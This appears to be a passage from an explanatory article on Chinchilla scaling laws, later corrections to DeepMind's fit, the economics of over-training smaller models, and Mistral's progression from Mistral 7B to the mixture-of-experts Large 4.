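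DeepMind had not released the underlying data, so the Epoch AI researchers recovered 240 of the runs from a chart in the paper, reading model size and compute from each dot's position and loss from its colour. Their refit gave an exponent of 0.51, with a standard error of about 0.02, and a ratio of around 20 tokens per parameter. They traced the poor fit to two mistakes. The paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The program that searched for the best coefficients had also stopped too early, because the team had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them, which made the values small enough to meet the program's stopping condition. The same fault produced the narrow confidence intervals, since the coefficients hardly moved from their starting values when the team repeated the fit on resampled data. Borgeaud, one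 of the paper's lead authors, confirmed this explanation in 2024.

This correction supported DeepMind's conclusion, because all three methods now agreed. It also showed that the estimate was imprecise, since the corrected fit is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for models trained with 10²⁶ FLOPs or more.

The second method, which Meta and DeepSeek later adopted, has a subtler flaw. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied it to noise-free data generated from DeepMind's formula and still got the wrong answer. The method fits a parabola to each valley, but when α and β differ, one side of the valley is steeper than the other, so the parabola's lowest point lies slightly to one side of the real minimum. The shift is the same at every budget, so the exponent is right but the number of tokens per parameter is wrong. The same happens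 if the tested model sizes are off-centre by a constant factor. If they drift further off-centre as the budget grows, the exponent is wrong too.

With DeepMind's exponents and perfectly centred sizes, the error in the token count is at most about 5%. The error can be larger in real experiments. Czech and colleagues estimate that the method overstated the best token count for Meta's largest Llama 3 model by about 60%, equivalent to wasting 6.5% of its training budget. On the recovered Chinchilla data, the equivalent waste was 38%, or 12.5% after they removed badly placed points.

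Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in DeepMind's paper differ by up to 15.2% from those implied by the architectures it lists. They refitted the formula with three versions of the counts, and the ratio of tokens to parameters stayed near 20 each time. They then deliberately distorted the counts. Multiplying every count by the same factor changed the ratio but kept it constant across compute budgets. Adding a fixed number to every count made the ratio rise or fall with compute, much as leaving out the embeddings had done in 2020. The study is reassuring about the parameter counts, but it used Epoch AI's fitting code, so it doesn't test the fit independently.

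### How firm is the number 20?

In June 2026, Liu and Gore argued in *Neural Scaling Universality* that α and β are both one third for all current language models, and that only the coefficients depend on the data and the architecture. If they are right, equal scaling is exact and the ratio of tokens to parameters stays constant as compute grows, but its value has to be measured for each family of models. Their main fit to the Chinchilla data treats a model's width and depth separately and gives 36 tokens per parameter. A simpler version of their formula, which uses only the total parameter count, implies about 24 from the same 235 runs.

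The estimates of 24 and 6 in the table are calculated from published coefficients. The 6 is for Chinchilla's own compute budget and comes from a fit that Czech and colleagues made to check their software, using only runs below 10²¹ FLOPs.

| Data and method | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|
| Chinchilla runs, first two methods (2022) | 20–25 |
| Chinchilla runs, formula as published (2022) | about 70 |
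| Chinchilla runs, corrected formula (2024) | about 20 |
| New runs with up to 901 million parameters (2024) | 11–22 |
| Chinchilla runs below 10²¹ FLOPs (2026) | about 6 |
| Chinchilla runs, exponents fixed at one third, total size only (2026) | about 24 |
| Chinchilla runs, exponents fixed at one third, width and depth separate (2026) | 36 |
| Farseer models, exponents fixed at one third (2026) | 21 |
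| Pythia models, exponents fixed at one third (2026) | 60 ± 38 |

Roughly equal scaling has held up well. The exponents that Czech and colleagues collected for standard models trained on web text range from about 0.45 to 0.58, excluding the 2020 result. With 100 times the compute, exponents in that range imply a model 8 to 14 times larger, far below the 29 times implied by the 2020 rule.

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is much less certain. Six of the nine estimates in the table come from the same set of DeepMind runs, and they range from 6 to 70 depending on the formula, the runs included and how carefully the formula was fitted. The best ratio also depends on the text, and DeepSeek found that it is lower for higher-quality data. Twenty is a sensible default for models like DeepMind's, but there is no good reason to treat it as universal.

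The uncertainty matters less than the range of estimates suggests, because performance changes little near the optimum. By Epoch AI's corrected formula, a developer with Chinchilla's budget who used 10 or 40 tokens per parameter would waste the equivalent of only about 3 to 5% of the compute. Gopher, with about one token per parameter, wasted the equivalent of half. A developer who wants a smaller model, for example to make inference cheaper, can therefore train it on well over the optimal number of tokens per parameter while wasting little compute.

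## Small models after Chinchilla and Mensch's strategy at Mistral, 2023 to 2026

Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter leaves out the cost of inference, which depends on the model's size and not on how long it was trained. After the Chinchilla paper, developers stopped routinely training on about 300 billion tokens. Within a year, some had gone far past Chinchilla's ratio to get good models that were cheaper to run.

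### LLaMA and the move past 20 tokens per parameter

*LLaMA*, by Touvron, Lavril and colleagues at Meta, including Mensch's future co-founders Lample and Lacroix, made this argument in February 2023. It said that Chinchilla's objective "disregards the inference budget", which becomes critical when many people use a model. For a given quality, it favoured the model that was fastest to run, even if a larger one was cheaper to train. DeepMind's rule recommended about 200 billion tokens for a 10-billion-parameter model, but Meta's 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after a trillion.

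LLaMA's 13-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3 on most tests with less than a tenth of the parameters, and it ran on a single GPU. The largest of the four LLaMA models, with 65 billion parameters, was close to Chinchilla in size and in its ratio of training tokens to parameters. It beat Chinchilla on nearly all the common-sense tests but trailed it on MMLU, possibly because Meta had trained it on fewer books and academic papers.

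Later models went much further. The table combines LLaMA's token counts with counts for other models from *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) and *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026). The ratios are calculated from these figures.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
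| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| LLaMA 65B (2023) | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 21 |
| LLaMA 7B (2023) | 6.7 billion | 1 trillion | 150 |
| Llama 2 7B (2023) | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 290 |
| Google's Gemma 7B (2024) | 7 billion | 6 trillion | 860 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 |

### When over-training pays for itself

Sardana and colleagues turned Meta's argument into a calculation. DeepMind had fixed the compute budget and looked for the lowest loss. They fixed the loss and looked for the lowest lifetime cost, which is

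6 × N × D + 2 × N × S

where S is the number of tokens the model will process for its users. The problem has no neat algebraic solution, so they solved it numerically. A developer who wants the quality of a compute-optimal model with 13 billion parameters, and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens, would save 17% of the total compute by training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer. For the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and 10 trillion served tokens, the best choice is 13.6 billion parameters and 2.84 times the data, which saves 28%. With little use, the optimum stays close to Chinchilla's.

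These percentages are based on the coefficients in DeepMind's paper, which favour smaller models too strongly. Those coefficients imply that a model half Chinchilla's size could match its loss with 16% less training compute, so over-training would save compute even if nobody used the model.

The corrected formula of Besiroglu and colleagues gives a less optimistic estimate. Chinchilla's size and data terms add up to 0.157. Halving the size to 35 billion parameters raises the size term from 0.081 to 0.104, so the data term must fall to 0.053 to keep the same total. That requires about 3.65 trillion training tokens, 2.6 times as many as Chinchilla used. Training then takes 1.8 × 10²³ more FLOPs, but serving each token takes 7 × 10¹⁰ fewer. The smaller model therefore breaks even after about 2.5 trillion served tokens, or roughly eight months at 10 billion tokens a day.

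The table repeats the calculation for other sizes. Every model in it has the same predicted loss as Chinchilla.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute | Served tokens to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1 | – |
| 50 billion | 2.1 trillion | 42 | 1.06 times | 0.9 trillion |
| 35 billion | 3.65 trillion | 104 | 1.3 times | 2.5 trillion |
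| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | 1,700 | 5.2 times | 24 trillion |

Halving Chinchilla's size while matching its loss takes modest extra training, but halving it again takes far more. Below about 11 billion parameters, the loss term for model size alone exceeds Chinchilla's size and data terms combined, so no amount of the same data would be enough. Better data or a better architecture can move this limit.

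Sardana and colleagues also trained 47 models, with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, to check whether such long training works in practice. The smallest was still improving at 10,000 tokens per parameter, and the others showed no plateau at up to 1,000. However, the loss formula overestimated the benefit of extra data at higher ratios when fitted only to runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter. Most of DeepMind's runs were at or below 100, so the 17.5-billion-parameter row is probably too optimistic.

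### Models that make several attempts

These calculations assume that a model answers each question once, but developers increasingly have a model attempt a hard problem many times and keep an answer that passes a check. A smaller model can make more attempts for the same money, which strengthens the case for over-training.

To estimate by how much, Roberts and colleagues added a term for the number of attempts, k, to the Chinchilla formula:

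L(N, D, k) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

The loss here reflects the chance that at least one of the k attempts is right. For a fixed inference budget, k is the budget divided by 2N, so halving the model's size doubles the number of attempts. The team fitted the formula to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. They took 85 of these from Porian and colleagues and trained the other 21 themselves, using many more tokens per parameter.

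They then compared the best over-trained model with the best conventional one on eight tasks, using the same training budget (2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs) and the same inference budget. The inference budget allowed about 27 attempts for a model with 37 million parameters, but only one for a model with 901 million. The over-trained models scored higher on all eight tasks. On a synthetic test of multi-step arithmetic, a 37-million-parameter model trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter succeeded 57.9% of the time, against 18.4% for a 901-million-parameter model. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, the scores were 49.9% and 27.3%. On a set of easy science questions, both models scored below 0.2%, so the difference there means little.

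Fine-tuning on three of the tasks reduced the recommended amount of over-training but did not remove its advantage. The formula predicted the results of the new, over-trained models to within about 3% on average.

The results are most relevant to work that a computer can check, such as code with tests or formal proofs. A set of 27 attempts counts as a success if any one is right, but someone asking an ordinary question may not know which answer to trust. The study also gives little direct evidence about large models, since the largest model trained for it had under a billion parameters.

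### Mistral 7B

Mistral released its first model in September 2023, after about four months of work. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) lists Mensch third of 18 authors. It argues that research on scaling laws had concentrated on two dimensions, capability and training cost, when the problem is "rather 3 dimensional (model capabilities, training cost, inference cost)". It appears to cite the Chinchilla paper for the two-dimensional approach. If so, this is the clearest case of Mensch connecting his DeepMind research to Mistral's models, and he did so by pointing out that the earlier research had omitted inference cost.

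The idea of treating inference as a third dimension came at least as much from Meta. LLaMA made the same point about inference eight months before the Mistral 7B paper appeared, and four of LLaMA's 14 authors, including Lample and Lacroix, co-wrote both papers.

Mistral 7B beat Meta's Llama 2 13B on every benchmark the team reported, and the older 34-billion-parameter LLaMA on most of them, including mathematics and code. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 52.2%, against 34.3% for Llama 2 13B. Its MMLU score of 60.1% equals the score DeepMind reported for Gopher, a model 40 times larger, although the two laboratories ran the test separately.

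Mistral's team estimated that Mistral 7B performed like a Llama 2 model more than three times its size on reasoning and comprehension, but only 1.9 times its size on factual questions. They attributed the gap to its small number of parameters, which limits how much knowledge it can store. RETRO used a text database to make up for the same limitation, but Mistral 7B has no such database.

Two changes to the attention mechanism, which lets a model use earlier tokens, also made the model cheaper to run. Grouped-query attention reduces the data the model keeps for each earlier token. Sliding-window attention limits each layer to the last 4,096 tokens, which cuts the memory needed for this data eightfold in a 32,000-token text.

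Jiang and colleagues don't disclose how many tokens they trained Mistral 7B on. Without that number, nobody outside Mistral can calculate the model's ratio of tokens to parameters, or separate the effect of over-training from that of better data. One can reasonably call Mistral 7B a product of the thinking that followed Chinchilla, but the paper doesn't give enough information to test a scaling law.

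### What Mensch has said about efficiency

Interviewers often make the connection to Chinchilla for Mensch. In *Safety in Numbers* (Midha and Mensch, 2023), a December 2023 podcast episode, the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz introduced him as co-author of the "pivotal" Chinchilla paper. In his 2024 conversations with Gil and McKinsey, Mensch explained Mistral's strategy without naming the paper.

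Mensch gave Gil a commercial reason for starting with a small model. Developers were already building on LLaMA 7B, but he said it "wasn't good enough", and his team thought they could make a much better model of the same size. They began with no GPUs and trained on about 500. He told McKinsey that price was among Mistral's main selling points and that open models let customers build "cheaper, faster, and better applications".

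Mensch told Gil, however, that Mistral had worked on efficiency first and then raised money to scale up, because "when you grow the compute, you need to increase the capacity of models", which is Chinchilla's rule. He still wanted to keep inference costs low, with models that were "very compressed".

Mensch also said that scaling laws imply a model of a given size eventually saturates. He thought a 7-billion-parameter model could be very strong at a specific task, but called fitting all the world's knowledge into it "quite ambitious" and advised against making models of that size multilingual. Asked about reasoning, he said that "if you want to sample heavily, you need to make them smaller". Roberts and colleagues quantified the same trade-off two years later.

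By June 2026, Mensch was talking more about infrastructure. In a CNBC interview, *Can Europe Build an AI Champion?* (2026), he described Mistral's business as "transforming electrons into tokens" and said that tokens were in short supply. The interviewer said Mistral had committed €4 billion to data centres in France and Sweden, with a target of 200 megawatts by 2027 and a gigawatt by 2030. In reply, Mensch described a new French site for serving customers and said there would be much more capacity in 2027. He still argued for efficiency, saying that companies can customise open models to run on smaller hardware. A model that needs less computation per token also lets a company that owns its data centres produce more tokens with the same chips and electricity.

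### From Mixtral to Mistral Large 4

Mistral used the mixture of experts to make its models larger without a matching rise in inference computation. Its first such model, Mixtral 8x7B, came out in December 2023. Each feed-forward layer has eight experts, and a router sends every token through two of them. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the model has 47 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for each token. These figures imply that each of the eight sets of experts has about 5.7 billion parameters and that all tokens share another 1.7 billion. The total is below the 56 billion that the name suggests because the shared parameters are counted only once. According to *Mixtral of Experts* (2024), Mixtral outperformed Llama 2 70B, a dense model that needs more than five times as much computation per token.

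Mistral Large 4 applies the same principle on a much larger scale. Mistral launched a preview on 6 October 2026. The company says the model has a trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and was trained from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell GPUs in its own European data centres. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) gives the more exact total of 1.05 trillion. Each token passes through 4 of 128 experts, plus one that all tokens share. Mistral published the weights on 29 October under a licence that requires other companies to pay to sell access to the model as a service.

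The nickname "le Chonk", from internet slang for a very fat cat, came from a joke. In June, social media users had made up a 30-trillion-parameter Mistral model called "Le Chaton Fat". Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, recounts that Mensch joined in with "It's actually le gros chaton", the big kitten. Lample said that still larger models would follow.

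Mistral also sells smaller models. The Ministral 3 series, with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters, is for laptops, robots and other local uses. Mistral Small 4 is a mixture of experts with 119 billion parameters, of which 6.5 billion are active, according to *Mistral Small 4 (Reasoning)*, a page from the independent AI testing company Artificial Analysis. The table's last two columns are calculated, assuming one byte of memory per parameter.

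| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | FLOPs per token | Memory for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion | 7 GB |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47 billion | 13 billion | 26 billion | 47 GB |
| Mistral Small 4 | 119 billion | 6.5 billion | 13 billion | 119 GB |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 41 billion | 82 billion | 675 GB |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1,050 billion | 49 billion | 98 billion | 1,050 GB |

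Mensch's 2022 routing study recommended experts for models with up to 1.3 billion active parameters, and Large 4 has far more. By the study's formula, a model with 128 experts and 49 billion active parameters would match a dense model of somewhat under 100 billion, so a trillion parameters would not be worthwhile. But the formula describes models trained for a short time. Mistral has evidently concluded that with longer training the benefit extends to larger models, though it has not published a dense model trained the same way for comparison.

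### Has Mistral given up on small models?

Large 4 has 150 times as many parameters as Mistral 7B, which looks like a return to the pursuit of ever-larger models that the Chinchilla research had called into question. The counterargument is that Large 4 needs only seven times as much computation per token. Independent tests and prices give some support to both views.

Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* compares the company's models as of 2 December 2026. On an index of nine demanding tests, Large 4 scores 26 at high reasoning effort, while Mistral Medium 3.5 scores 5 and Small 4 scores 4. Scale has greatly improved capability, and the smaller models are no substitute for Large 4 on hard tasks.

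The price per token has risen much less than model size, as the defence of sparsity predicts. Mistral charges $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens for Large 4. For Small 4, Artificial Analysis' *Mistral Small 4* lists $0.15 and $0.60. Large 4 therefore costs about four times as much per token but has nearly nine times the total parameters and 7.5 times the active ones.

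But customers pay for finished work, and the cost per task differs much more than the price per token. By Artificial Analysis' figures, an average task on the index costs $2.06 with Large 4 at high effort, about 50 times the $0.04 it costs with Small 4. Since the price per token differs only fourfold, most of the gap must come from Large 4 processing far more tokens on each task. Large 4 also takes 15 minutes per task, compared with 1.7 for Small 4. A low cost per token is therefore a poor guide to the cost of a model that reasons at length, and neither the Chinchilla formula nor the count of active parameters takes the length of that reasoning into account.

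Further training can reduce that cost without changing the model's size. The preview of Large 4 scored 25 at $4.21 per task, and the released version scores slightly higher at half the cost. Maier reports that Mistral spent about three more weeks on reinforcement learning between the two versions, after which the model used 30% fewer output tokens on a test of command-line work and its score rose from 28.3% to 41%.

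Sparsity doesn't reduce the memory a model needs. The router may choose any expert for the next token, so all the weights have to be in memory, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* points out for Mixtral. Small 4 needs slightly less computation per token than Mistral 7B did, but 17 times the memory, and Mistral lists four Nvidia HGX H100 units as the minimum for running it. Mistral can spread the cost of this hardware over the many users of its own service. A customer who runs the model privately, as Mistral encourages, has to pay for all of it, even if the machines are often idle. Large 4 is efficient mainly for organisations that can use it heavily.

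Mistral's rivals are also efficient. Large 4 is the strongest open-weight model from outside China, but Maier places it tenth of 23 models on Artificial Analysis' index, behind the leading Chinese open models. The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) suggested in August that DeepSeek's V4 Flash might be the best value available, at $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.27 per million output tokens. The output price is less than half of what Mistral charges for Small 4. The most impressive evidence in 2026 that small models can still improve a great deal came from a competitor, the Chinese company Alibaba. Willison called its Qwen 3.8 27B "truly astonishing" after comparing it with models of 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters.
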